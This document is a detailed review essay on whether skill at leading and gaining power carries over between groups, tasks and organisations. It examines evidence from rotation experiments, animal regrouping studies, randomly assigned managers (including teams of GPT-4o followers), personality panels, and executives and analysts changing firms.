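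In *The predictive value of psychological type and self-monitoring on leadership* (1995), participants completed four group tasks and rated one another after each. Differences between individuals accounted for 65 percent of the variance in general impressions of leadership and 61 percent of the variance in ratings of leadership behaviour, both close to the middle of Kenny and Zaccaro's range. The study also measured behaviour objectively, and the variance in actual behaviour didn't match the variance in the ratings. The 65 percent therefore describes how consistently people looked like leaders to their peers, which can differ from how consistently they acted like leaders, as it did among the school administrators of 1949.

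*Investigating the role of personal attributes in leadership emergence* (1995) reports an experiment in which 173 undergraduates did two contrasting tasks, each with different partners. One task emphasised competition and persuasion, and the other emphasised cooperation and sharing information. Group members rated and ranked each other, while trained observers coded every act of leadership and made their own rankings. People who scored high on dominance and intelligence tended to lead, according to both peers and observers. The peer ratings were also related to the coded behaviour, so they at least partly reflected what people did in the group.

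A later experiment, reported in *A Dyadic Approach to Leadership Emergence*, used 99 cadets, who may have had more practice at hierarchy. They completed four tasks in groups of three, with changing partners, and then named the members they saw as leaders. Dominance and intelligence again predicted who emerged as a leader, and the type of task had no effect. However, cadets were less likely to nominate someone they perceived as showing more leader behaviour, which doesn't fit easily with any simple account of how people become leaders.

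Dominance in these studies is a questionnaire score for initiative and self-assertion, which is broader than the intimidation that Cheng and colleagues measured in their moon exercise. Smith cites a 1969 experiment in which 69 percent of highly dominant people became the leader of an all-male pair, and a 1986 replication in which 73 percent did. Chance would give 50 percent. In Smith's groups of four, students who scored high on dominance, intelligence and general confidence in their abilities became leaders more often than everyone else, and students who scored low on all three did so less often.

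These results don't establish that the stable factor is skill. A dominant person may try to lead every group, while an equally able but less eager person doesn't. Rotation designs seldom give both the same reason to try, so a consistent inclination to lead can look like a consistent ability. Changing the membership removes the effect of reputation, because new colleagues haven't seen the person lead before, but not the effect of height. According to the University of Kentucky, groups tend to choose tall and large people as leaders, although size makes no appreciable difference to how well they lead. The person share therefore includes the effect of height along with those of other stable traits.

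### Adapting to the group, or just talking

Kenny and Zaccaro conceded that their analysis "in no way illuminates what personality trait" keeps leadership stable. People who lead in many groups may work out what each group needs and adapt to it, or they may behave the same way everywhere and happen to suit most groups.

Psychologists who favour the flexible version have mostly studied self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to social cues. Kilduff and Day (1994), in *Do chameleons get ahead*, borrow the psychologist Mark Snyder's description of high self-monitors as people who ask what kind of person a social situation calls for, and low self-monitors as people who ask how to be themselves in it. If high self-monitors lead in group after group because they adapt their behaviour to each one, that would come close to a general power competence.

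The evidence for this is mixed. Zaccaro, Foti and Kenny found in 1991 that high self-monitors tended to emerge as leaders. *The emergence of female leaders* (1995) found the same among 160 people in mixed-sex groups of four, but each group did only one task, so the result can't show that adapting from task to task helped. Walsh's 1992 study used four tasks and found no such link. *The predictive value of psychological type and self-monitoring on leadership*, which was designed to resolve the conflict, also found no link. If flexibility were the main reason for stable leadership, the link should be clearest in experiments with several tasks, but two of the three that used several tasks didn't find it.

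Some researchers also doubt that such chameleons are real leaders. Lei (2023), in *Do chameleons lead better*, recounts an exchange on this between Arthur Bedeian and David Day. Bedeian held that real leaders strive to be authentic and have little wish to manage impressions. Day replied that groups accept high self-monitors as leaders because they are better at meeting other people's expectations. As Lei points out, Bedeian was talking about a motive and Day about an ability. The ability is the relevant one for the question of who gains power.

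The rival explanation, the babble hypothesis, is that how much people say determines who becomes leader, and the quality of what they say doesn't matter. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020) explains why earlier evidence was unsatisfactory. Some experiments restricted how participants could communicate or what they could know, and more natural studies often ignored differences in traits or roles. Causation could also run in reverse, because once a group starts to treat someone as its leader, others may direct their questions to him, which makes him talk more.

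The 2020 study let groups interact more naturally and allowed for these complications. Speaking time still had a direct effect on who emerged as leader after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. In PsyPost's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), Neil MacLaren, one of the researchers, asks whether speaking time itself matters or merely accompanies something else, such as interruptions, posture or changes in pitch. He also suggests that researchers may not yet have found a good way to score the content of speech, which matters for the hypothesis because a poor measure of quality will make quality look unimportant.

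Listeners' interpretations probably matter too. *Signaling with babble*, by Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, finds that variability in speaking time is related to who emerges as leader in a different way than the amount of speaking time is. It also suggests that gender differences in who emerges may come partly from how others interpret the same signals. A habit of talking could therefore help one person more than another.

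If talkativeness accounts for most of the stability, the person share is real but only weak evidence about power in general. Someone who leads by talking will do well in face-to-face discussions but will have no advantage in a sealed-bid auction. A rotation experiment that recorded speaking time in every group could show how much of the person share remains after subtracting the effect of talkativeness. Researchers could also check whether repeat leaders say different things in different groups, as the flexible explanation predicts.

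### Regrouping animals

Barnlund's design changed the setting every time, so it can't separate interaction from luck. Running the same group twice would help, but people remember who led last time. This is less of a problem with animals. In 2002 Ivan Chase and colleagues let small groups of cichlid fish form a hierarchy, kept the fish apart for a while, then reassembled the same groups. Most groups formed a different order the second time, which shouldn't have happened if rank simply reflected each fish's own qualities.

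The fish and their companions hadn't changed, so neither a general ability nor a special talent for one setting can explain why the ranks did. The order seems to depend a good deal on how the encounters happen to unfold. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) uses evidence from hens and cichlids to criticise the usual approach to hierarchies. That approach treats a hierarchy as a set of individuals with more or less of some valued quality and tries to work backwards to what produced it.

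Milewski, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles*, let male mice settle into groups of four, then regrouped them with strangers of equal rank. Four former leaders shared one cage, for example, and four former bottom-ranked mice shared another. All 52 new groups had a clear hierarchy within 70 minutes. In the 24 groups observed for another day, every top mouse kept its place. Neither body mass nor earlier dominance score, based on fights won and lost, predicted a mouse's new rank.

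The regrouping had removed most of the individual differences in dominance, so the result is weak evidence that such differences don't matter. Half of the original top-ranked mice had dominance scores between 4.74 and 5.66, and half of the bottom-ranked ones scored between −4.74 and −3.58. A score that barely varies within a cage can't predict much there. (Dropping person A from the table of invented scores had the same effect.) Milewski and colleagues didn't test mixed cages, where former leaders might well have beaten former subordinates. Past rank and past cage were still related to some outcomes. Groups of mice from the top two ranks started fighting sooner than groups from the bottom two, and former cage-mates tended to reach similar ranks in their separate new groups.

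Recent history can outweigh individual qualities even when the group is familiar. *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns* (van der Marel, Francis and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers removed captive monk parakeets from a stable group and later put them back. The returning birds did not regain their old rank, whether it had been high or low. By contrast, hierarchies among the fish in *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* formed quickly and largely in order of size.

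These animal studies don't settle the question for humans. Mice and cichlids gain rank mostly through threats and fights, in which an early win can lead to more wins, whereas members of a student group can agree to follow someone. Human experiments also mix people who differ widely in dominance and intelligence. But the animal studies do show that a clear, stable hierarchy is poor evidence that its leader was the ablest member, because four animals of equal former rank form such a hierarchy in just over an hour.

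### Student groups with little at stake

Most participants in the human experiments were students, and the tasks were short. Short tasks give first impressions a lot of influence, which favours people who are tall, talkative or keen to take charge. Students are fairly similar in age and education, which probably makes the differences between them look smaller than they would in a random sample of adults. The tasks should have the opposite effect. Persuading strangers and sharing information with them both happen in conversation, so success in one should carry over to the other more readily than to trading or running a guerrilla army.

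Peer ratings measure whom a group accepts as leader. They don't show whether the group chose well, which is easier to test by appointing leaders at random, or whether the same qualities bring power over the course of a career, which requires career records. Little depended on the outcome of these sessions, so participants had little reason to resist someone who took over. A student who took over the discussion faced no coalition and no rival with a job to lose, and she had to keep her position only until the session ended.

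## How leaders perform when assigned at random

A group may willingly follow someone who leads it badly. To measure how well people lead, researchers have to assign leaders to teams at random. Otherwise confident or popular people take the role, and the best leaders may end up with the best teams. Ben Weidmann and David Deming of Harvard Kennedy School, with colleagues, have developed experiments that assign leaders this way. The experiments measure leader effectiveness rather than who emerges as leader, so they test whether skill at using authority carries over from one team to the next.

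### Crediting a person with a team's surplus

The method was first used to study ordinary team members. *Team Players* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021) tested 255 people individually on three kinds of task: memorising material, spotting patterns in shapes, and finding the highest value of an unknown function. Each person then did similar tasks in three or four randomly formed groups of three. Some people's groups consistently scored higher than the members' individual results predicted. A member one standard deviation better at raising groups above their predicted scores increased a group's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about two-thirds of the effect of individual skill at the task.

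Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How do you identify a good manager?*, applied the method to managers. They first tested everyone alone on the kinds of problem the teams would face. They then assigned each manager at random to four teams in turn, and used the individual scores to predict each team's result:

predicted team score = 0.21 × manager's skill + 0.27 × workers' average skill

Every quantity is in standard deviations from the average. Suppose a manager one standard deviation above average gets a pair of workers one standard deviation below it. The formula predicts a team score of −0.06. If the team scores 0.30, its surplus is 0.36. If the manager's other three teams have surpluses of 0.10, 0.40 and −0.06, the average across all four teams is 0.20, and the researchers credit the manager with this average.

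A single surplus could reflect luck, or two workers who happened to get on well. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one manager would keep getting such workers, so a surplus that persists over many teams is probably due to the manager. But with only four teams per manager, each average still includes some luck, so the spread of the averages exaggerates how much managers differ. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that separates lasting differences between managers from noise, much as calculating a person share does.

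### Eight minutes in charge

The experiment took place at the University of Essex with 555 participants, mostly graduate students, whose average age was 25. Each of the 186 managers sat between two workers, and all three solved numerical, spatial and verbal problems on their own computers for eight minutes. A team's final score was its lowest score across the three categories, so a high score in one couldn't make up for a low score in another.

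The manager decided who worked on what and could change the assignments at any time. Only the manager could see the team's overall score, but the screen didn't show which category was holding the team back, so the manager had to ask. Workers' pay didn't depend on the team's score, so managers couldn't motivate them with money.

A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.28 without adjusting for individual problem-solving skill. Workers one standard deviation more skilled raised it by 0.27. By this measure, the manager mattered about as much as the two workers' combined ability.

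Squaring 0.28 gives a person share of about 8 percent. In the 1995 Virginia Tech experiment with four group tasks, the person share for general impressions of leadership was 65 percent. The comparison is rough, because a team's score also depends on the workers and on luck during the eight minutes, while a rating is about one person. Still, these figures easily allow for people who seem like leaders to group after group but make little difference to what those groups achieve.

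The managers' results with three of their teams predicted how the fourth would do, but explained only about 2 percent of the variation. This shows that managers differ, but it is far too little to forecast how any one team will do.

Among managers chosen by lottery, only fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and economic decision-making skill clearly predicted performance, with correlations of .22 and .23. The researchers measured decision-making skill with a game about assigning workers to tasks. Managers in the experiment also had to assign workers to tasks, so the second correlation may reflect that similarity more than general skill. Age, gender, work experience and personality had no clear relation to performance.

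Scores on the Political Skill Inventory, a questionnaire about understanding colleagues and using that understanding to influence them, did not predict performance either (the correlation was −.04). Political skill is probably the closest thing to power competence that the researchers measured. But people rate their own skill on the questionnaire, and those ratings can be badly wrong.

Weidmann and colleagues also looked at what the better managers did. In 13 percent of teams, when time ran out, someone was still working on a category that was already far ahead and so couldn't raise the score. Managers one standard deviation above average allowed this about half as often. They were also more likely to begin by giving each person the most suitable category, and their workers solved problems faster than the workers' earlier tests predicted. (Faster workers directly raise the team's score, so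 some of that last connection is automatic.)

### People who asked to be in charge

Before the teams formed, all participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be a manager. In 20 of the 39 sessions, the job went to those who wanted it most, and in the other 19 it was assigned by lottery. Participants gave their ratings without knowing which rule applied. Extraverts and people who liked taking risks tended to want the job more, and men wanted it somewhat more than women did.

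Teams whose managers wanted the job scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. According to the published abstract, people who chose to manage did worse, but the evidence is weaker than this unqualified claim suggests, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.27 to +0.02. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers randomised whole sessions but calculated the margin of error as if they had randomised each team separately. It would be safer to conclude that wanting the job brought no noticeable benefit.

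Overconfidence may be part of the reason. People who wanted to be in charge overrated their performance by 0.41 standard deviations more than others did. Among managers chosen because they wanted the job, those who rated their own people skills more highly did worse at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of −.37) and tended to get less out of their teams.

In a study described in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Don't Confuse Ambition With Effective Leadership*, researchers at the school randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of people to be leaders or team members. Observers rated highly ambitious leaders no better than less ambitious ones, but highly ambitious people were 4 to 10 times as likely to believe they had above-average leadership ability.

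Wanting to lead and leading well seem to be largely separate, but that doesn't settle whether people who want power are good at getting it. In the Essex sessions, keen participants got the job by giving a high number, while most organisations would make them compete for it. Competition might filter out people who lead badly, or it might reward overconfidence. The Essex participants also weren't choosing between power and obscurity, because they knew that both roles paid the same on average and were told to pick the one "that best fits your skills".

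### Beyond the original task

The four Essex teams all did versions of the same task, so a manager's consistency across them is evidence only of near transfer. In 2021, Weidmann and Deming ran a more demanding test, in which 85 of their groups also attempted a code-breaking puzzle that was not used to identify good team players. Groups whose members averaged one standard deviation higher on the team-player measure scored 0.145 standard deviations higher on the puzzle, which could easily be chance (p = 0.185). But the test could also have missed a real effect, because measuring each person in only four groups gives a noisy score.

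Weidmann and colleagues searched LinkedIn for the Essex managers and found usable job histories for 73. Managers who had done one standard deviation better in the experiment had received 0.16 more promotions a year, against an average of 0.25. The link held after they controlled for intelligence, age, gender, ethnicity and personality. This result comes closest to measuring power competence, because a promotion is a gain in position and an office career is very different from eight minutes of puzzles.

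Laboratory performance explained 16 percent of the variation in promotion rates, a correlation of .40. But each manager's skill was estimated from only four teams. That estimate is so imprecise that, by a rough calculation from the published figures, the correlation would be only about .43 even if management skill determined promotions completely. Promotions also depend on other things, so the correlation found in these 73 people was probably high by luck.

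A promotion may not bring authority over anyone, as when a data analyst becomes a senior data analyst. The researchers also counted moves from a low-wage country to a similar job in a high-wage one, such as from software developer in Lagos to software developer in London. The record starts at graduation, so some of the promotions probably came before the experiment, and people might have learned at work what helped them in the laboratory. Such learning is a small concern, since managers with more work experience did no better in the experiment.

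In the second outside study, researchers tested 225 grocery store managers at a large South American retailer on decision-making, fluid intelligence and emotional perceptiveness, then linked their scores to 28 months of store records. The retailer's headquarters regularly moves managers between stores, so the researchers could compare sales before and after these moves to estimate how much depended on the manager and how much on the store. The method resembles the Essex design, but the managers were not randomly assigned.

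They report that a manager one standard deviation better, as measured by estimated effect on sales rather than by skill tests, raises a store's annual sales by 25 percent, or $4.1 million. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher on the decision-making test had sales about 4.9 percent higher, but this estimate is based on only 94 managers.

Even the 25 percent may be too high. The researchers used sales records to classify some managers as better than those already at a store, then used the same records to measure how sales changed after the better managers arrived, so some increase was bound to appear. The variance of manager effects reported in their appendix, for the largest set of stores linked by managers' moves, implies a sales gain of roughly 11 to 13 percent per standard deviation. At that rate, one standard deviation of tested skill would correspond to a gain of only about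 2 percent.

Scores on a test of decision-making skill predicted performance in both the laboratory and the stores, which suggests that at least one component of good management is useful in very different settings. Fluid intelligence predicted performance only in the laboratory. No store manager took part in the Essex experiment, so nobody has observed the same person managing in both settings, and we don't know whether the best student managers could run a supermarket.

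### Replacing the followers with AI

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, observed the same 249 leaders in two conditions. Each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI agents running on GPT-4o. About half started with the human teams and the rest with the AI teams.

Every team faced a hidden-profile problem, in which each member has clues that the others lack. In one puzzle, teams had to identify a rare fish and the virus that had infected it. The leader and followers communicated by text, and followers could write only to the leader. The leader had to collect the clues, rule out options and assign a probability to each of five possible answers. The researchers wrote new puzzles so that the model couldn't have seen the solutions in training.

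Leaders' average scores with humans and with AI correlated at .67. The standard correction for luck in the two averages divides this correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in the averages that isn't luck. The reported corrected correlation is .81, which would result if both reliabilities were about .83 (.67/.83). Controlling for typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving similar puzzles alone reduced the corrected correlation to .69 (raw .52).

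These correlations are high, but they show near transfer, because the type of puzzle, the rules and the leader's job stayed the same while the followers changed. A leader who asks clear questions and keeps track of the answers will do well with any followers who reply sensibly. Social skill may have carried over less completely. Leaders who used more positive language tended to do better with human teams (a correlation of .25), but this correlation was only about half as strong with AI teams.

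With both kinds of follower, the better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams. The number of words exchanged made no clear difference. In the experiments on the babble hypothesis, by contrast, people who talked more were more likely to emerge as leaders. Talking a lot may help someone become a leader without making them a good one, but a text chat with an appointed leader is very different from a discussion among equals.

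Leaders mattered much more in this experiment than at Essex. The effects in the table are not adjusted for individual skill, and the last column shows their squares. The effects for the hidden-profile teams come from *Leadership Skills* (2025), a summary by NBER, the American economics research body.

| Teams | Effect of a leader one standard deviation better | Share of variation that follows the leader |
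|---|---|---|
| Essex teams | 0.28 | 8% |
| Hidden-profile teams, human followers | 0.61 | 37% |
| Hidden-profile teams, AI followers | 0.67 | 45% |

Weidmann and colleagues estimate that leaders account for more than half of the variation in scores, but their calculation counts some luck as the leader's effect. With only six scores per leader, differences between leaders would appear to explain about a sixth of the variation even if all of it were random.

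The gap between the two experiments probably has more to do with the leader's role than with how general the skill is. In the hidden-profile task, all information passed through the leader, who alone gave the answer. At Essex, the workers' solutions also counted towards the score, and the weakest category limited the total. The person share will tend to be larger the more a role lets one person determine the result, so a high share partly measures power the leader already holds.

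### No rivals to beat

Nobody in either experiment had to win the leadership from a rival. At Essex, a lottery or a number on a form decided who managed, and workers could not depose the manager or form a coalition to replace one. The hidden-profile leaders controlled the only channel of communication. The lack of a contest lets the experiments measure effectiveness well, but it also removes the stage at which power competence would matter. The best manager at Essex might lose every election, and a skilled office politician might manage badly there by leaving both workers on the wrong puzzles.

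The nearest thing to a contest was a minor part of the 2021 experiment, in which each group nominated a "Reporter" to enter its answers. Weidmann and Deming found no association between being a good team player and being nominated. Because the researchers had deliberately presented the job as collaborative, it carried almost no authority, and few people would have had much reason to compete for it. A better test would let some teams elect their managers after a real campaign, assign managers to other teams by lottery, and then repeat the elections among new rivals. That would show whether the same people keep winning and whether their teams are better off than those with randomly assigned managers.

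## Careers: power over a lifetime and after a change of organisation

Unlike the experiments with assigned leaders, careers involve contests for power. Several people usually want the same promotion, council seat or chief executive's job, and the losers may spend years trying to win it. But people aren't randomly assigned to careers, so someone who keeps winning may be skilled, or may be rich, well connected or keener than everyone else.

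### Leadership roles over a lifetime

Kyoung Won Park, Richard Arvey and Yew Kwan Tong (Leadership Quarterly, 2011) applied the logic of a rotation design to women's leadership roles. They compared these roles across areas of activity and periods, and estimated how much of the variation was associated with the woman, the area and the period. From 381 observations in a sample of 572 women, they calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.20.

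That figure implies very different person shares depending on whether it describes a single setting or an average over several. If 0.20 describes one area of activity in one period, the person share is 20 percent, and a woman's average over six such combinations would have a coefficient of (6 × 0.20) / (1 + 5 × 0.20), or 0.60. If 0.20 already describes an average over six combinations, the person share for a single one is only 4 percent. Both calculations treat areas and periods as interchangeable. Park, Arvey and Tong take the result to mean that about 20 percent of the variance in leadership is due to individuals, which suggests that the figure describes a single area and period, but their wording doesn't quite settle it.

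Even 20 percent is far below the 49 to 82 percent that Kenny and Zaccaro estimated from Barnlund's laboratory groups. If scores follow a normal distribution, two women picked at random would swap rank order about 44 percent of the time when the area or period changed, compared with 50 percent by pure chance. Knowing that a woman led in one part of her life therefore does little to help predict whether she leads in another. Her record over many areas and decades would be a much better guide.

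A gap between the two estimates is to be expected, because opportunities to lead are less equal in ordinary life than in Barnlund's study. Barnlund's participants all had the same chance to lead, for the same length of time, while others watched. Outside the study, a capable woman may work for a firm with no vacancies, or spend ten years looking after children or parents. A record of roles is also a cruder measure than a colleague's rating, and crude measures make people look less consistent.

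Like any person share, the 20 percent also includes stable differences other than skill, such as ambition, good health or family money.

### Extraverts rise, and disagreeable people do no better than others

Studies of personality and power often measure both at the same time, so it is unclear which came first. A manager may be rude because rudeness got her promoted, or because nobody dares to object now that she is in charge. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using personality questionnaires that people had filled in as students, then contacting the same people about 14 years later. It reports two such studies, both with analysis plans registered in advance.

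In one study, 457 graduates of three American universities rated their influence over decisions and their control over subordinates, and reported how high they ranked in their organisation. These answers formed a single power score. In the other study, which had 214 different graduates, 540 coworkers also rated the graduates' power and behaviour. The table shows the difference in power, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in each trait, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

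| Trait, measured in student days | 457 graduates | 214 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Disagreeableness | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15) |

Disagreeable people (those who tend to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish) gained no measurable advantage in power. Being moderately disagreeable didn't help either, and disagreeable people did no better in organisations with a combative culture. Extraverts gained more power, but the correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in power.

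Anderson and colleagues suggest that disagreeable people do some things that bring power but neglect other ways of gaining it, so the effects cancel out. They asked the second group of graduates and their coworkers about four kinds of behaviour and found the following correlations.

| Behaviour at work | With power | With earlier extraversion | With earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (e.g. intimidating others) | .21 | .14 | .22 |
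| Political (e.g. building alliances with influential people) | .49 | .37 | −.09 |
| Communal (e.g. caring about others' well-being) | .36 | .21 | −.23 |
| Competent (e.g. being highly effective at the job) | .45 | .28 | −.11 |

Extraverts engaged more in every behaviour associated with power. Disagreeable people intimidated others more but helped them less. They also scored slightly lower for political and competent behaviour, though these differences could be due to chance. In the statistical model, someone one standard deviation more disagreeable gains about 0.11 standard deviations of power by being more aggressive and loses about 0.16 by being less generous, which leaves almost no net effect.

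This explanation is plausible and fits the Colombian villages where dominant people attracted both gifts and punishment, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result. The researchers measured personality before power, but they measured behaviour and power at the same time and partly through the same coworkers. They therefore can't tell whether intimidation helped a department head rise or her position now allows her to intimidate people.

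The same problem affects the correlation of .49 between political behaviour and power, which is the most interesting number in the table because political behaviour is about as close as these questionnaires come to power competence. At Essex, managers who rated themselves as politically skilled did not get better results from their teams, so perhaps political skill helps people rise without making them better at the job. However, powerful people also find it easier to make influential friends, and someone who builds many alliances may want power more rather than be better at getting it.

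Neither study followed the same person's power through several organisations. The graduates worked in many industries, so extraversion seems to help in a wide range of settings, but an extravert who rose in one firm might not have risen in another. The sample of 457 graduates also excluded anyone who worked alone or in an organisation with fewer than five employees, so it left out some people who would rather found a company than rise within one.

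### How much traits predict

Larger collections of studies give similar figures for single traits. In 2002, Timothy Judge and colleagues statistically pooled results from 73 samples in a meta-analysis. Five broad personality traits had correlations with leadership effectiveness ranging from .16 for conscientiousness to .24 for extraversion and openness to experience. A 2004 meta-analysis of 151 samples found a correlation of .21 for intelligence.

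These traits overlap, so their effects can't simply be added. *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership* (DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2011) estimated their joint effect from 13 existing meta-analyses and 46 further studies. Intelligence, gender and the five personality traits together explained 22 percent of the variation in leaders' rated effectiveness, equivalent to a correlation of about .47. They explained 14 percent of the variation in group performance, and would have explained almost as much without intelligence. They explained 6 percent of the variation in followers' satisfaction with the leader and 2 percent of the variation in followers' job satisfaction. The calculations correct for measurement error, so raw scores would predict less.

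Extraversion correlated at .31 with ratings of a leader's effectiveness across 63 studies, but at .00 with the group's performance across only three studies with 135 participants in total. The second estimate is compatible with a modest effect in either direction, so the two correlations don't establish that extraverts impress people without improving their group's performance.

An average over many studies also can't show whether a trait helps everywhere. Extraversion would have an average correlation of .24 if it correlated at .24 in every kind of organisation, or at .48 in half of them and not at all in the rest. In the second case it would be a local advantage rather than part of a general ability. And because these meta-analyses concern effectiveness, they are at best indirect evidence about who gets power.

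### Twenty executives leave General Electric

People who change organisations provide a more direct test. In 2006, Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria of Harvard published an analysis of 20 executives who had left General Electric, an American conglomerate famous for training managers, to run or chair other companies. General Electric made products ranging from light bulbs to jet engines and owned a bank and a television network, so its managers had learned to manage in very different businesses.

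According to Adam Smith, Esq., a website about managing law firms, the researchers sorted the executives by experience. Some had cut costs in mature businesses such as lighting, some had expanded growing businesses such as medical systems, and some had managed capital through the booms and slumps of businesses such as aircraft engines. The researchers then used industry reports to judge what each new company needed. The executive's experience matched that need in nine of the twenty moves.

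Shareholders earned 14.1 percent a year more than market trends predicted in the nine matched companies, and 39.8 percent a year less in the eleven mismatched ones. John Trani had overseen years of growth at General Electric's plastics business before he joined the toolmaker Stanley Works, which had flat sales and needed to control costs. Three years later its shares were trailing by 10 percent a year. Steve Bennett, by contrast, went to the software company Intuit to make it grow, and its revenue rose by an average of 17 percent a year over his first five years.

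If matching matters this much, the skill of running a company is fairly specific to certain conditions. But 20 executives is a very small sample, and share prices move for many reasons. Poor results after a mismatch may also be due more to the company than to the executive. A manager used to growth will usually count as mismatched in a declining industry, where companies may disappoint investors whoever runs them. If the researchers already knew how the companies had fared when they classified the moves, hindsight could also have influenced their classifications.

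The executives clearly kept their reputation when they changed companies. *Training the Top at GE* (Hansen, 2008) reports that the hiring company's share price jumped at 17 of the 20 appointments, with an average gain of $1.1 billion across the group. But the figures for matched and mismatched moves together imply that later returns averaged about 15 percent a year below trend, so investors had apparently paid for the General Electric name.

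The initial jump in the share price also makes later returns harder to interpret. When investors expect a new chief executive to do well, the price rises at once, and the executive must then beat those expectations to earn shareholders an above-trend return. A poor return can therefore mean that the executive was worse than investors expected, rather than worse than whoever would otherwise have got the job.

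All twenty had also succeeded at gaining power, because each had just obtained a top job at another company. An executive might be excellent at getting such jobs in any industry but good at doing them in only one. To measure skill at getting them, researchers would need data on the General Electric executives who applied elsewhere and were turned down.

### Analysts, brokers and the help of colleagues

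*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg and Lee, 2008) examines whether star stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, remain stars after changing employers. *Experience Matters?* (Hamori and Koyuncu, 2015) summarises this line of research as showing that analysts' performance dropped after another employer poached them. People had considered analysts' skills easy to transfer, and an analyst can follow the same companies at a new employer with much the same information.

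Losing help from colleagues may explain part of the drop. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Stars Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* contrasts retail brokers with salespeople who serve large institutional investors. The salespeople are more likely to work in teams, so a firm that hires one doesn't get the colleagues who contributed to the earlier results. Brokers' performance carries over better to a new firm, and the article recommends hiring them from outside while training institutional salespeople from within.

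Continued success after a move to a new organisation doesn't prove that a person's skill carried over. A broker whose clients follow him to a new firm will bring in commission there even if he has lost the talent that attracted them. Comparing brokers who kept their client lists with brokers whose contracts forced them to start again could separate the effect of skill from that of existing clients.

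Analysts and brokers also have little authority over anyone, so these studies are only loosely related to power. They are relevant here because an analyst's results are much easier to measure than a chief executive's. If even analysts perform worse after changing firms, a chief executive's record at one company may be a poor predictor of their performance at the next.

### Chief executives who have done the job before

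Few chief executives move directly from running one company to running another. Jenter and Cziraki found that more than 80 percent of new chief executives were current or former employees or board members of the company that appointed them, and only 3 percent were hired away from the chief executive post at another firm. More have held such a post earlier, often with another job in between.

Hamori and Koyuncu examined the 501 chief executives of America's 500 largest listed companies in 2005, 98 of whom had previously been chief executive of a different company. They measured each company's profits relative to its assets and sales over the three years after the appointment, compared with others in its industry. They took account of the company's earlier profits and whether the new chief executive came from outside.

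Companies led by experienced chief executives did somewhat worse than those led by beginners. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations of company performance, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Earlier experience as chief executive | Approximate number | Gap from those with none |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 98 | −0.21 |
| Moved directly from the earlier post | 57 | −0.29 |
| Held another job in between | 41 | −0.13 |
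| Earlier company of similar size | 30 | −0.54 |
| Earlier company of different size | 68 | −0.09 |
| Same or related industry | 79 | −0.23 |
| Different industry | 19 | −0.13 |

The researchers regard the overall gap as only marginal evidence. The gaps for direct moves, similar-sized companies and related industries are clearer. But when the researchers compared the 98 experienced chief executives with one another, only the size of the earlier company made a clear difference. The contrast between industries in the table could easily be due to chance, especially since one group has only 19 people.

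This result is odd because skill normally carries over most easily between similar settings. Hamori and Koyuncu argue that experience can create bad habits for the next job. A chief executive who moves between two companies of similar size may assume both work the same way and repeat what succeeded before, while someone who enters an obviously different company knows there is more to learn.

In the General Electric study, by contrast, executives did better when the new job resembled the old one. Perhaps facing a similar business problem helps, while moving to a company of similar size only encourages false confidence. That would reconcile the findings, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers say in advance which similarities should help and which should mislead. A simpler explanation may be that the two groups of chief executives differed in drive or ability before they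 moved. In this sample, many of those from companies of a different size had previously run start-ups or small family firms and were moving up to a much bigger job, while those from similar-sized companies were moving sideways.

Bragaw and Misangyi (2015), in *The Value of CEO Mobility*, found a similar pattern using shareholder returns instead of profits. They studied 654 chief executive appointments at American companies between 2001 and 2004, of which 130 went to people with earlier experience in the role. Each month of that experience was associated with a return about 0.2 percentage points lower in the third year of the new job. The experienced group averaged 58 months, which implies a return about 12 points lower, although rounding in the published figure allows anything from 9 to 15.

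However, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers only compared people with and without experience. The loss seems to depend on long experience. One person had already been chief executive for 22 years, and a few veterans like that could strongly affect the estimate.

The monthly loss was smaller for people who had run publicly traded companies and so had already learned to deal with analysts and large investors. It disappeared for those from industries with unusually unstable growth. Bragaw and Misangyi suggest that people who manage constant change are less likely to become set in their ways. This fits the idea that a general skill consists of adapting to each setting, but the evidence is limited. Only 66 of the experienced chief executives came from publicly traded companies, and only those 66 had data on their earlier industries. If about a quarter of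 them came from unstable industries, as in the sample generally, the result depends on fewer than 20 people.

### Better at getting the job than at doing it

Experience benefited the chief executives more than their companies. Bragaw and Misangyi found that each month spent as a chief executive during the previous five years was associated with about 0.7 percent more total pay at the start of the new job, after adjusting for company size and other differences. The extra pay came in bonuses, shares and options rather than salary. Without those adjustments, average pay was $6.8 million for experienced chief executives and $5.9 million for first-time ones, a gap that could be due to chance. They also cite evidence that boards are 70 percent less likely to dismiss experienced chief executives.

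Earlier success helped these former chief executives gain more power, in the form of money, a top job and protection from dismissal, even though shareholders did no better and probably did worse. Such executives may be better at negotiating, or boards may treat the title as a mark of quality. The pattern would be hard to explain if boards rewarded only good management.

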